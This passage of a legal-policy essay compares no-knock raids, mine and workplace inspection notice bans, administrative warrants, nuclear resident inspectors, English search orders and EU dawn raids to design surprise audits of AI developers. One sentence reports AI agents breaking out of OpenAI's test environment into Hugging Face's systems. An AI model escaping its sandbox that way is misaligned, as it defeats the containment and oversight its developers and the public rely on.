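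The justices also disagreed about whether lawsuits deter violations. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, noted that nobody had cited a reported case in which a plaintiff won more than nominal damages for this violation alone. Scalia replied that nobody knew how many claims had been settled out of court, and that lower courts were letting reasonable claims proceed "unimpeded by assertions of qualified immunity", the defence that protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. Later cases give each of them some support. In *Geiger v. Sloan* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the plaintiffs had successfully alleged a no-knock violation. *Houston officer who fired fatal shots in no-knock warrant case granted qualified* (Roebuck, 2026) reports that a court granted immunity to a former officer because he reasonably believed he was carrying out a lawful warrant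 when the shooting began. That ruling seems to have been about the shooting and not the missing announcement, so it does not directly contradict Scalia, but it does show that a family can lose someone in a no-knock raid and recover nothing from the officer who fired.

The outcome in *Hudson* resembles the old civil rule from *Semayne's Case*, which made a sheriff who broke in unlawfully pay for the trespass but let his seizure stand. If AI audits followed this rule, a developer could claim compensation when auditors arrived earlier than the contract allowed, but could not make them disregard what they found.

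### No-knock entry since the death of Breonna Taylor

Just after midnight on 13 March 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, broke into the apartment of Breonna Taylor, a 26-year-old emergency medical worker, to search for drugs. A judge had approved a no-knock warrant. The officers later said they had knocked and announced themselves anyway. Taylor's boyfriend, Kenneth Walker, said he had heard banging but nobody saying "police". He took them for intruders and fired one shot. The officers fired 32 rounds and killed Taylor. They found no drugs in her home, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *DOJ limits use of chokeholds, no-knock entries by federal officers*.

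The detective who applied for the warrant relied partly on the evidence-destruction exception. His affidavit stated that the traffickers had a history of trying to destroy evidence, and he used much the same words for the other addresses he wanted to search. The Supreme Court had rejected a similar general claim about drug dealers in *Richards*. A judge approved the warrant anyway, which suggests that asking for specific facts achieves little if nobody checks them. Federal prosecutors later charged two former officers over the drafting of the warrant, but a judge dismissed those charges at the government's request, according to the newsletter Executive Functions.

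Critics had long complained that some police departments used no-knock entry routinely. Louisville banned no-knock warrants within months of Taylor's death. Virginia banned them in 2020, and Tennessee and Washington State followed in 2021. Courts in Oregon (1986) and Florida (1994) had already held that magistrates had no power to issue them. Virginia also departed from *Hudson* by barring prosecutors from using evidence that officers obtain in breach of the ban.

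The federal government changed its policy on no-knock warrants in September 2021. In the Justice Department's *Chokeholds & Carotid Restraints; Knock & Announce Requirement* (2021), Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco told federal agents to seek such a warrant only if announcing themselves would create an imminent threat of physical violence. A senior prosecutor and a senior agent both had to approve the request before it went to a judge. Monaco acknowledged that this was stricter than the law required, and that agents would have to knock even when they had reason to believe someone might destroy evidence. In an exceptional case, such as a national security matter, agents could still ask a judge for a no-knock warrant if the evidence was significant enough and the risk of its destruction great enough. The head of the agency and either the U.S. Attorney or an Assistant Attorney General had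 to approve that request first.

Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche rescinded that policy on 2 March 2026 and again allowed no-knock entry when there is a risk that evidence will be destroyed, according to Davis Vanguard's *Justice Department Lifts Strict No-Knock Entry Procedures* (2026), which relies on reporting by MS NOW. In May 2026, *Obtaining Evidence*, a chapter of the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors, still set out the 2021 limits.

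Blanche wrote that officers should be able to do their work "to the fullest extent permitted by law". A department spokesman, Chad Gilmartin, said that the old policy had "unduly hindered and unnecessarily endangered" agents and that the new one would protect officers and the integrity of investigations. The argument for the police is that a warning gives a suspect time to pick up a gun or flush drugs, and that officers at a door have to decide within seconds. Former prosecutors replied that agents could claim a risk of evidence destruction in "nearly every search". Vanita Gupta, who helped write the 2021 policy, called the change a step backwards and said that the law enforcement agencies consulted at the time had generally supported the limits.

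Monaco decided that losing some evidence was better than risking a shooting. Inspectors at a data centre rarely face that choice, because they arrive unarmed at a building where the staff are awake and working. Her policy therefore only weakly supports always warning an AI developer. Her exception for national security may be a closer parallel, since an inspector investigating a dangerous model could be looking for evidence that exists nowhere else and that the company could delete in minutes.

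## Workplace and mine inspections: where warning the site is an offence

Police normally have to announce themselves unless they have a reason not to. Federal workplace inspectors in the United States, by contrast, arrive without notice unless they have a reason to give it, and anyone who warns the site without permission commits a crime.

### Who may warn an employer

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects most private workplaces. Under section 666(f) of Title 29 of the U.S. Code, a person who gives advance notice of an inspection without the Labor Secretary's authority faces a fine of up to $1,000, up to six months in prison, or both. The offence covers "any person", so it applies to OSHA clerks as well as plant managers.

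OSHA's *Advance notice of inspections* (29 CFR 1903.6) allows four exceptions to the ban on advance notice. OSHA may give notice when there is an apparent imminent danger, so that the employer can deal with it sooner. It may also do so when an inspection needs special preparation or would work best after business hours, when it has to make sure that the right people are there, or when the area director decides that notice would make the inspection more effective and thorough. The area director normally has to authorise the notice, which can come no more than 24 hours before the visit except in cases of imminent danger or other unusual circumstances. An employer who receives notice must promptly tell the employees' representative, so people who know how the plant usually runs also learn of the visit.

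All four exceptions serve the inspection or the workers' safety, not the employer's convenience, but they would still cover most of the practical reasons for warning an AI developer, such as arranging an escort. Police need reasonable suspicion under *Richards* before they can skip the announcement, whereas an OSHA inspector needs no reason to arrive unannounced, even at a company that nobody suspects of anything.

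The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 is stricter. Section 103(a) provides that "no advance notice of an inspection shall be provided to any person", with an exception only for health officials gathering information. *What qualifies as 'advance notice' under the Mine Act?* (Doran and Lopez, 2022) reports that people in the coalfields used to phone mines to warn that inspectors were coming. The criminal penalty is the same as OSHA's. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) can also seek an injunction or a civil penalty against the company, and managers can be personally liable.

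In one case before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, the Labor Secretary argued that the ban on advance notice applies whatever the reason for the notice, though an inspector may contact a specific person directly to get an escort. The Secretary also argued that giving notice violates the ban whether or not the mine then corrected any hazards. Under that reading, the government does not have to prove what the warning changed, which is often impossible to establish.

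### Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010 methane ignited at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia coal mine run by a subsidiary of Massey Energy. The fire set off coal dust that had built up through the mine, and the explosion killed 29 miners. MSHA called it the largest coal mine disaster in the United States in 40 years.

MSHA's inspectors had been arriving without notice, as the Act required, but the front gate was a long way from the mine. Guards at the gate announced them over the radio, and dispatchers called the foremen underground. One dispatcher told investigators the guards alerted him "every time". A former worker said the warnings began when inspectors crossed a bridge on the way to the mine. Several dispatchers said senior managers had ordered them to pass on the warnings.

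According to MSHA's accident report, the miners used the time to spread rock dust, which makes coal dust inert, and to hang ventilation curtains more tightly. Managers redirected air to the section where the inspector was heading, which left less for miners elsewhere. If a crew could not fix a hazard in time, the foreman shut the section down so the inspector would not see it operating.

Very little of this was destruction of evidence in the ordinary sense. The miners were tidying up, and if inspectors had needed grounds to expect destruction of evidence before arriving unannounced, they might not have had any. A flat ban on advance notice covers tidying up as well. But it could not have solved a different problem at Upper Big Branch. The company kept two sets of books, recording some hazards in internal production records and leaving them out of the examination book that inspectors read.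 Even an unannounced inspector would have been given the incomplete book.

MSHA had failed to prevent the disaster it was investigating, so it had a motive to stress how well the company had hidden problems. Its internal review, MSHA (2012), repeated the finding that foremen used the warnings to correct violations before inspectors got underground. The criminal cases are better evidence because they tested the point in court. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Upper Big Branch Mine Superintendent Sentenced To Prison*, superintendent Gary May admitted giving advance warning of inspections, often in code, and concealing poor airflow, piles of loose coal and shortages of rock dust when he knew inspectors were coming.

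Despite the warnings, inspectors identified 549 violations at the mine in 2009, according to Wall, Wood and colleagues in *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, the government's reply to an appeal by Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship. The manager in charge of the mine testified that Massey had an understanding that paying fines cost less than preventing every violation. More surprise would have done little to change that. After the explosion, about 90 percent of the dust samples from the affected area failed the rock-dust standard, a shortage far too widespread to fix in a few minutes. The warnings probably worked because the crew only had to fix the section the inspector was about to visit. A developer that knows which logs an auditor will sample has the same advantage, so auditors may need to keep their choice of logs secret as well as the date.

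The investigation led to five convictions.

| Defendant | Position | Convicted of | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughie Stover | Head of security at the mine | Lying to investigators about the warnings; trying to destroy records | 36 months |
| Gary May | Superintendent of the mine | Conspiring to impede MSHA | 21 months |
| David Hughart | President of another Massey division | Conspiring to impede MSHA and to violate safety laws | 42 months |
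| Thomas Harrah | Former miner | Faking a foreman's licence while carrying out safety examinations | 10 months |
| Don Blankenship | Chief executive of Massey | Conspiring to violate safety standards | 12 months |

Hughart had no direct part in running Upper Big Branch, according to KIOS's *Former Massey Exec Gets 42 Months*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Goodwin Announces Former Massey Executive Sentenced To 42 Months In Prison* reports that he admitted that he and others at Massey had warned mining operations of inspectors' arrival, so the practice was not confined to one mine. Blankenship was also indicted for conspiring to defraud the government, but the jury convicted him only on the charge concerning safety standards. He later tried to have the conviction set aside because prosecutors had withheld documents, some of which showed hostility among MSHA staff toward him and Massey.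 An appeals court refused because the documents would probably not have changed the verdict, according to Justia's *United States v. Blankenship* (2021).

None of the five was convicted of the advance-notice offence, which carries a maximum sentence of six months. Prosecutors got longer sentences under general laws against conspiracy, false statements and obstruction.

Stover's case also shows the limits of telling people to keep records. After the explosion, the mine's lawyers ordered staff not to destroy any documents, and someone posted a copy of the order above the shredder. Cogburn (2012), in *United States of America v. Hughie Elbert Stover*, recounts that in January 2011 Stover had a guard throw security records into a dumpster at the mine. The guards had routinely logged their illegal warnings in those records. The FBI recovered them because nobody had emptied the dumpster, but investigators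 might not be able to recover a deleted computer log.

### The half hour after the inspector arrives

Miners kept warning each other about inspectors after Upper Big Branch. In April 2012, an inspector listening in on a Kentucky mine's phone heard someone underground ask the dispatcher, "do we have any company outside?" The dispatcher said he thought so. MSHA cited the operator, KenAmerican Resources, which argued that the ban on advance notice applied only to the government's own staff and that the dispatcher had not known where the inspectors were going. In *KenAmerican Resources, Inc. v. United States Secretary of Labor*, Judge Helene White (2022) rejected both arguments, and a penalty of $18,742 stood. The inspector had testified that it took about 35 minutes to reach the working areas, long enough for miners to hang a ventilation curtain or clean up some coal.

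An announcement at the door of a house gives the occupant a few seconds, but at the gate of a large site it can give the people inside half an hour. Inspectors of AI developers face a similar problem, because an auditor who signs in at reception may still be hours from the relevant records while an engineer in another city can delete them immediately. Even an unannounced inspection may therefore give staff time to delete records, unless the inspectors can secure the logs before staff hear about it.

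In 2015, employees of Mill Branch Coal at a Virginia mine used an underground texting system to announce MSHA inspectors, state inspectors and the company's own internal auditors, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Coal Company Pleads Guilty to Providing Advance Notice of MSHA Inspections* (2017). Mill Branch dismissed employees, pleaded guilty to the advance-notice offence and paid $260,538 in fines and other obligations. The staff were apparently hiding things from their employer as well as from the government. An AI developer's managers might likewise welcome an audit in good faith and still find that somebody had warned the team under review.

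Criminal cases like this one are uncommon. The National Law Review notes that the Justice Department has to agree that a workplace-safety case is worth prosecuting and winnable, and few cases meet that test. The ban's main practical effect may be to make clear to guards and dispatchers that warning others of an inspection is not part of their job.

### When an inspector needs a warrant

A ban on advance notice keeps a visit secret, but it does not get the inspector inside if the owner objects. The Fourth Amendment may then require a warrant, and while the inspector is getting one, the owner knows an inspector wants to come in. Over about fifty years, the Supreme Court worked out when inspectors need a warrant and how they can keep the element of surprise.

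*Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) arose after San Francisco prosecuted a tenant, Roland Camara, for refusing to let housing inspectors into his home without a warrant. Justice Byron White, writing for a six-to-three majority, held that Camara had a right to insist on a warrant, but made it much easier to get than a criminal warrant. Inspectors did not have to suspect a violation in Camara's flat. They could establish probable cause by showing that they chose what to inspect by reasonable standards, based for example on the age of the buildings or the time since the last inspection. White expected inspectors to ask for entry first and normally to seek a warrant only after a refusal, unless they had a complaint or another good reason to enter at once. This sequence is close to the one in *Semayne's Case*.

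The Court applied the same rule to businesses on the same day, in *See v. City of Seattle*. Norman See had refused to let a fire inspector into his locked commercial warehouse without a warrant. White held that the city could not punish him for refusing, at least where the inspector wanted to see areas closed to the public.

The Supreme Court soon made exceptions to the warrant requirement. In *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), it accepted that Congress had broad power over inspections of liquor sellers, but ruled against federal agents who had broken into a locked storeroom, because Congress had provided a fine for refusing entry and had not authorised force. In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), it upheld a warrantless inspection of a gun dealer. Justice White wrote that unannounced and even frequent inspections were essential for the law to deter anyone, and that a warrant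 requirement could easily frustrate them.

The Supreme Court considered this argument for ordinary workplaces in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). An OSHA inspector came to an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho, after it came up in the agency's selection process. The owner, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained about him. When he learned that nobody had, he refused to let the inspector into the working area without a warrant. The Labor Secretary argued that inspectors needed surprise because, although some hazards are built into a plant, an owner could correct or disguise many others while the inspector was getting a warrant.

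Writing for a five-to-three majority, White ruled against the Secretary. He thought most businesses would let inspectors in without a warrant. If a business refused, OSHA could ask a judge for an ex parte warrant, which the judge grants after hearing only from OSHA, and then return unannounced. The inspector would need only to show that OSHA had picked the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria. In dissent, Justice John Paul Stevens doubted that such a warrant would add much protection.

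White's answer has a weakness if the inspector seeks a warrant only after being refused entry, because the owner can fix violations before the inspector returns. OSHA can avoid this by getting the warrant before the first visit, which its regulations now allow in some circumstances, such as when an employer has turned inspectors away before.

An ex parte warrant for an AI developer would work in much the same way. A regulator could draw up a neutral schedule for inspecting training clusters, show a judge that the developer's turn had come, and arrive with the warrant. The developer would get no warning, and the regulator would not have to accuse it of anything. An inspector on a routine first visit could get this warrant even though they could not meet the *Richards* standard.

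### Closely regulated businesses

Some industries get even less protection. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld warrantless inspections under the Mine Act after the president of a Wisconsin quarry refused to let an MSHA inspector continue without a warrant. The Act required at least two inspections a year for surface mines and four for underground ones, and operators knew what standards inspectors would apply. Inspectors could not force their way in. If an operator refused entry, the government had to seek an injunction in court, where the operator could raise objections.

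Justice Harry Blackmun turned the earlier cases into a three-part test in *New York v. Burger* (1987). Police had inspected Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn without a warrant, under a state law on vehicle dismantlers, and found stolen cars. For a closely regulated business, Blackmun held, a warrantless inspection is reasonable if it meets these conditions:

1. The government has a substantial interest in the regulatory scheme behind the inspection.
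2. The scheme needs warrantless inspections to work. In Burger's case, stolen parts could pass through a junkyard quickly, so inspectors had to come often and unannounced.
3. The inspection programme is certain and regular enough to substitute for a warrant. The law must tell the owner that inspections will happen and what they cover, and must limit the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

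The Supreme Court upheld New York's law by six votes to three. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that it neither set how often inspectors would come nor stopped them from singling out one yard. Under the third condition, an owner gets notice that inspectors will come, but not on which day.

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) narrowed the exception. Los Angeles required hotels to keep a guest register and show it to any police officer on demand. A hotelier who refused could be jailed for up to six months. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for a five-to-four majority, held that a hotelier must be able to take an objection to a neutral decision-maker before being penalized. An officer could hand over a subpoena on the spot, without probable cause, and the hotelier could then ask an administrative judge to cancel it.

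The worry was that a hotelier might falsify the register before the hearing. Sotomayor replied that officers who reasonably suspected this could guard the register until the hearing, which she expected would not take long. She also said officers could still make surprise inspections with an ex parte warrant. Justice Antonin Scalia ridiculed the idea of guarding the register. He thought police would have to either seize the book or linger in the lobby, both of which could bother the hotel more than a quick look.

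Scalia's objection is weaker for computer logs. An inspector could have the system make a locked copy, which nobody would read until a judge had ruled, and leave the original in use. The developer would then gain nothing by deleting logs during the delay. Copying model weights is riskier because the copy could be stolen, so an inspector might record only a digital fingerprint of them. The fingerprint would no longer match if anyone changed the file, but it would not prevent deletion. It would also take some trust, or technical skill, to be sure that the locked copy of the logs was complete, and the developer might argue with some force that copying its logs was already a seizure.

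### Is AI development closely regulated?

In *Patel*, Sotomayor counted only four industries that the Court had treated as closely regulated: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and running an automobile junkyard. Hotels did not qualify, because nothing inherent in running one poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Hotels need licences and must meet sanitary standards, but she reasoned that if general rules like these were enough, nearly every business would be closely regulated.

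On that reasoning, an AI developer has a good case for being treated like a hotel. American law requires it to file some reports but does not license it or set detailed standards for how it trains models, and the new state audit laws are far less extensive than the Mine Act. AI developers are also hard to define as a category, since banks and hospitals train models too. A developer's logs can hold millions of private conversations, which are more sensitive than anything an inspector would find in a quarry. A regulator may also struggle to show that it needs to inspect without a warrant, since it can get one ex parte on neutral grounds.

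The regulator could answer that a short history of regulation does not settle the matter. In *Donovan v. Dewey*, Marshall wrote that it would be absurd to look only at how long the government had regulated an industry, because nuclear power, a new industry that might pose enormous dangers, could then never be subject to warrantless inspection. The case for an inherent risk to the public is also much stronger for frontier AI than for hotels, particularly after agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. A statute could deal with the problem of definition by covering only models above a set amount of computing power.

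A court would probably side with the developer today, because no detailed inspection scheme exists. If Congress passed one, the court could well decide the other way. This is a little circular, since the government would weaken companies' protection by regulating them more, but the reasoning in *Burger* and *Dewey* works this way. A regulator that lost could still arrive unannounced with an ex parte warrant, so it would mainly lose the convenience of not having to ask a judge.

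### When the auditor is private

All of these cases concern government inspectors. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government. J. C. McDowell's employer had dismissed him, broken into his office safe and desk, and taken his private papers. The company later gave some of them to the Justice Department, and McDowell asked for them back before prosecutors could use them against him. The Court refused because no official had taken part in the break-in, but McDowell could still sue the people who took the papers. Justices Louis Brandeis and Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented.

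A developer that hires an auditor has agreed to the visit, and that consent would make the search lawful even if the Fourth Amendment applied. The companies that signed the White House accord could therefore agree to unannounced inspections without raising any constitutional question.

The Fourth Amendment can apply to a private company's search if the government is sufficiently involved. *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) concerned federal rules on drug and alcohol tests for railway workers. One set of rules required railways to test crews after serious accidents. Another only allowed them to test after certain lesser incidents and rule violations, so the government argued that those tests were private. Justice Anthony Kennedy disagreed. The government had overridden state laws and union contracts that stood in the way, barred railways from bargaining away the power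 to test, claimed a right to receive some of the results, and required workers who refused a test to leave their posts. Kennedy thought this was enough encouragement and participation to bring the tests under the Fourth Amendment.

He still upheld the tests, without requiring a warrant or any suspicion of the particular worker. One reason was that the body steadily eliminates alcohol and drugs, so the evidence could disappear while a railway waited for a warrant.

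A law that only required developers to hire an auditor of their choice would involve less government direction than the rules in *Skinner*. The auditor would look more like a government agent if the law also fixed what the auditor had to examine, overrode the contract's limits on access, sent the findings to a regulator and punished refusal. Courts judge this on all the circumstances, so the exact line is uncertain. If the auditor did count as a government agent, the audit could still go ahead, but the government would have to make the search reasonable, most likely with a warrant or a scheme that passes the *Burger* test.

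The Mine Act's ban on advance notice would not help a private auditor either, since it covers only inspections under the Act. At Mill Branch, the company could dismiss employees who warned that its internal auditors were coming, but the advance-notice offence covered only the warnings about MSHA. A developer that wanted surprise audits to work would have to ban such warnings in its staff rules and its contracts with data-centre operators.

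### Inspectors who are already inside

Much of the argument over notice does not arise at nuclear power plants, because inspectors are on site all the time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses the plants, began stationing resident inspectors at them in the late 1970s and extended the programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The inspectors have offices at the plant, watch tests and maintenance, read the operators' logs and walk around the site. The Commission rotates them after some years so that they do not become too close to the people they inspect.

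The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulation on inspections, 10 CFR 50.70, requires a plant to give a resident inspector immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees, once the inspector has met the usual security and radiation-safety rules. Most of the practical reasons for notice do not apply to resident inspectors, because the plant has already checked who they are and they work there every day, so they can find the control room without an escort. Specialist teams still visit from outside, usually on a schedule that the plant receives in advance.

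The same regulation forbids the plant's staff and contractors to announce an inspector's arrival or presence to others at the site unless the inspector asks them to. So even continuous access leaves a short notice period to worry about, between when somebody sees the inspector approaching and when the inspector opens the door.

Inspectors stationed permanently at a site can still miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The leak had gone on for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. The plant's operator later admitted that its employees had given the Commission false information about the condition of the lid.

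An AI developer could give a resident auditor a desk, a staff badge and permanent read-only access to its logs. The auditor could then check the logs at any hour without telling anyone. But the system would probably record what the auditor opened, and the developer's engineers might be able to read that record. To keep the checks private, the developer would have to block the teams under inspection from seeing the record, much as a nuclear plant stops its guards from announcing that an inspector has arrived.

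## Civil search orders and competition raids in Europe

In *Semayne's Case* the judges refused to let a sheriff break a closed door for a private creditor. English judges in the 1970s kept to that principle, but they began ordering occupiers to let private claimants in.

### An order to give permission

The order takes its name from the Court of Appeal's decision in *Anton Piller KG v Manufacturing Processes Ltd* (1975). Anton Piller, a German maker of electric motors and generators, had designed a frequency converter for IBM's computers. Its British agent, Manufacturing Processes Limited, held Anton Piller's drawings and a confidential manual. In October 1975 two of the agent's managers told Anton Piller, on their own initiative, that their employer was secretly passing Anton Piller's designs to other German companies. Documents from those companies supported the story, including a telex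 that promised a prototype with "exactly the same features as the Piller type".

Anton Piller wanted to sue, but feared that the agent would burn the papers or send them abroad as soon as it heard about the lawsuit, so its lawyers went to court without telling the agent. Justice Brightman ordered the agent to stop copying the designs but refused to let Anton Piller search for documents. He accepted that the agent might suppress evidence, but thought civil courts had to run that risk in all but extreme cases, because a rich company could turn such a search into "an instrument of oppression" against a small one.

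The Court of Appeal heard Anton Piller's appeal in private, again without the agent present, and allowed the search. Lord Denning, who presided, insisted that the order was not a search warrant and that no English court could authorise anyone to enter a man's house to look for incriminating papers. The order told the agent to permit the search, and if it refused, Anton Piller's people "must not force their way in". But a refusal would put the agent in contempt of court, which a judge can punish with a fine or prison, and the court could also count the refusal against it at trial. If AI auditors drew an adverse inference from a refusal, as Brundage and colleagues propose, the developer would not also risk being held in contempt.

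Lord Justice Ormrod set three conditions for an order, which later courts adopted. First, the claimant must have an extremely strong case on its face. Second, the claimant must face very serious damage. Third, there must be clear evidence that the defendant has incriminating material, and a "real possibility" that he will destroy it before the court can hear both sides. Denning was stricter on the last point, requiring a "grave danger" that vital evidence would disappear.

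A real possibility is a low standard. Neither judge mentioned any sign that the agent had destroyed papers before or was planning to, so they seem to have inferred the risk from its secret dealings. The US Supreme Court later required more specific facts in *Richards*. The requirement of a very strong case and very serious damage was supposed to keep the English orders rare. An auditor on a routine visit to an AI developer could not meet either condition, since the auditor isn't accusing the developer of anything.

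The agent obeyed the order and let the searchers in, but one of its directors was abroad with one of the most important files. Anton Piller saw the file after a delay, and its barrister told the judges that he was still not satisfied it had come back intact. Surprise at one address had not protected evidence elsewhere. An AI developer's logs may be in several data centres, so inspectors would have to secure all the centres at the same time.

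### Five hundred orders a year

Anton Piller's barrister, Hugh Laddie, knew of only seven earlier applications for such an order, according to the law report, *Piller KG v. Manufacturing Processes*. Ormrod expected judges to grant them rarely. But judges granted about 500 a year between 1975 and 1980, mostly against people selling pirated records, tapes and video cassettes. By the end of the 1980s the number had fallen to between 50 and 100 a year, as video piracy declined. These yearly figures come from the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Chappell v. the United Kingdom* (1989).

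The claimant had to promise to pay for any damage the order caused the defendant. Anton Piller was a foreign company, so it also had to back its promise with a £10,000 bond. A defendant could win damages even if he lost the main case. The promise gave claimants a reason not to exaggerate, which an American police officer asking for a no-knock warrant does not have in the same form. Claimants also had to tell the judge every important fact, including those that hurt their own case, because the defendant was not there to raise them. They could not use a search to look for accusations to make.

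The claimant's own solicitor carried out the order. He had to promise to explain it in everyday language, to tell the defendant about the right to get legal advice, and usually to keep custody of whatever the searchers took. A solicitor who broke these promises could go to prison or lose his career.

These safeguards did not work well enough. In a 1986 case brought by Columbia Pictures, Justice Scott said that judges had granted the orders too readily and with too little protection for defendants. A search often closed the defendant's business before any court had heard his side, and damages years later could not undo that. *Lock International Plc v Beswick* tightened the test in 1989. The claimant had to show a "paramount need to prevent a denial of justice", and even overwhelming evidence that the defendant had behaved wrongfully in business did not necessarily justify a search.

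Anthony Chappell's case showed how a search order could go wrong on entry. Chappell ran a club through which about 4,000 subscribers exchanged video cassettes, many of them pirated. In February 1981 two film companies and two trade bodies obtained an order to search his premises, where he also lived. Their investigator, a former policeman, had told the local police that he considered some of Chappell's films obscene. The police got their own warrant and arranged with the plaintiffs to search on the same morning.

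A detective and some of the film companies' people came to the door together. The woman who answered refused to let them in until she saw the police warrant, and then the whole group entered. Chappell therefore had no proper chance to refuse the film companies entry, although his right to do so was what distinguished their order from a search warrant. Sixteen or seventeen people then searched the building at once. The film companies' solicitors read his correspondence and took some private papers along with 377 cassettes. The companies' lawyers had mentioned the police visit to the judge who made the order, but had not told him plainly that the two searches would be simultaneous.

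The English Court of Appeal called the entry "disturbing" but let the order stand, partly because Chappell admitted dealing in a substantial volume of pirated material. He then complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the search had violated his right to respect for his private life and home. In 1989 the court unanimously ruled against him. It agreed that an order made without hearing the defendant needs effective safeguards against abuse, but found the limits on time, numbers and use of the material sufficient. Chappell also argued that an independent court official should have carried out or supervised the search. The court rejected this argument because the solicitors risked heavy penalties if they broke their promises.

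### The supervising solicitor

English judges soon gave other defendants much of what Chappell had asked for. In *Universal Thermosensors v Hibben* (1992), Sir Donald Nicholls criticised a search that had begun at about 7:15 a.m. at a house where a woman was alone with her children. He suggested that an experienced solicitor from outside the claimant's firm should serve each order and supervise the search, and official rules later required this.

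This supervising solicitor explains the occupier's rights, stops the searchers from going beyond the order, and reports to the court on the search and what was taken, according to HCR Law's *The role of supervising solicitors in search and seizure orders*. The claimant's solicitors pay the supervisor, as the same firm notes in *Supervising Solicitors*, but the supervisor answers to the court. A developer likewise pays the AI auditor it hires, but that auditor currently answers to no court.

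The supervisor also makes it safer to give the occupier some time. Under the model order that English courts used until April 2025, the occupier could ask for a delay of up to two hours to get legal advice. But he had to let the supervising solicitor in at once, leave the listed items alone and tell nobody except his lawyers. With a neutral person already inside, an occupier can take advice without having the same chance to tidy up as the miners at Upper Big Branch. The arrangement works less well for computers, because a solicitor in the office can't see what someone deletes remotely.

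For digital evidence, courts have therefore turned to imaging orders, which let a specialist copy the occupier's devices and cloud storage. *Search and imaging orders*, by Jennings, de Jongh and Oakley, traces the present rules to a 2020 judgment by Lord Justice Arnold, who thought copying would often be the most effective way to stop anyone from altering, destroying or hiding the evidence. A new model order covering both searches and imaging came into use in April 2025. Griffin Law's *Imaging orders* explains that the claimant cannot read the copy unless the judge allows it at a second hearing, where the occupier can object.

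So only the copying has to be a surprise, because once a neutral specialist has a complete copy, the occupier can have a week's notice of the examination and gain nothing by deleting the original. English courts already make such orders, and the copy is close to the locked copy of a developer's logs that could answer Justice Scalia's objection in *Patel*. But copying won't capture everything an AI auditor wants to see, such as whether a neglected safeguard was on before the inspectors arrived, unless the system logged it.

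### How the European Commission raids a company

An English claimant has to persuade a judge to order a search, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can order an inspection itself when it suspects a company of fixing prices or breaking other competition rules. (Its powers over AI models come from a different law, the AI Act.) Article 20 of *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003) requires the Commission to notify the national competition authority "in good time" before the inspection, but doesn't require it to notify the company. The company usually learns of the inspection when officials arrive, and the Commission uses the nickname "dawn raids" on its *Inspections* page.

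Inspectors sometimes come with only a written authorisation, in which case the company may refuse the inspection. If they bring a formal decision, the company must submit. The decision must state the subject and purpose of the inspection, the date it begins, the penalties for obstruction, and the company's right to challenge it in the EU courts. Inspectors may then enter the premises, examine business records in any medium, copy them, seal rooms or records for as long as necessary for the inspection, and ask staff to explain what they find.

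The stated subject of an inspection limits what inspectors can look for. In a case brought by Deutsche Bahn, Germany's national railway, the Commission had told its inspectors beforehand about a separate complaint that the inspection decision did not cover. They found documents relating to it, and the Commission ordered two more inspections. The Court of Justice annulled both later decisions in 2015. Inspectors may use a document outside the subject if they come across it by accident, but not if they were prepared beforehand to find it. The same problem would arise if an auditor sent to count an AI developer's chips also copied staff messages about an unrelated model.

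Copying data helps the Commission keep raids short. In *Nexans* (2020), the Court of Justice allowed inspectors to copy data on site without reading it all first and to finish examining it in Brussels. Continuing an inspection at the Commission's offices can still cost a company up to €300,000, according to responses to a Commission consultation described in Hogan Lovells' *A new pitch for EU Antitrust*.

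National courts get involved mainly when a company resists. The member state must then help the inspectors, if necessary with police, and its law may require a judge to approve the use of force. The Commission can ask for that approval beforehand as a precaution. The judge checks that the Commission's inspection decision is genuine and that the force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask why the Commission suspects the company. But the judge may not demand the Commission's file or decide that the inspection is unnecessary. Only the EU courts can review whether the decision was lawful, and they normally do so after the inspectors have left.

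Homes get more protection. The Commission must reasonably suspect that someone keeps relevant business records there, and a national judge must authorise every home inspection in advance. The officials also have no power to seal anything in a home.

Under *Marshall v. Barlow's*, the main check on an American inspection is a warrant obtained before entry, whereas the European procedure leaves much of the checking until afterwards. Checking afterwards suits cases where a company could destroy evidence quickly, but it requires more trust in the authority. Even if a court later rules against the inspection, the inspectors will still know any trade secrets they saw at an AI developer.

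### A broken seal in Munich

On the afternoon of 29 May 2006, four European Commission officials and six from the German competition authority began an inspection of the energy company E.ON Energie in Munich. They could not finish that day, so they put the documents they had selected in a room, locked the door and stuck a plastic seal across the door and its frame. They took the key with them, but another twenty were in circulation, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2012 judgment in *E.ON Energie AG v European Commission*.

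Like a tamper-evident log, the seal that Commission inspectors left at E.ON Energie overnight could show interference but could not keep anyone out. Peeling it off makes the word "VOID" appear permanently on the seal and the surface beneath. When the inspectors returned at about 8:45 the next morning, "VOID" was visible all over the seal, which had moved by about two millimetres. The Commission fined E.ON Energie €38 million.

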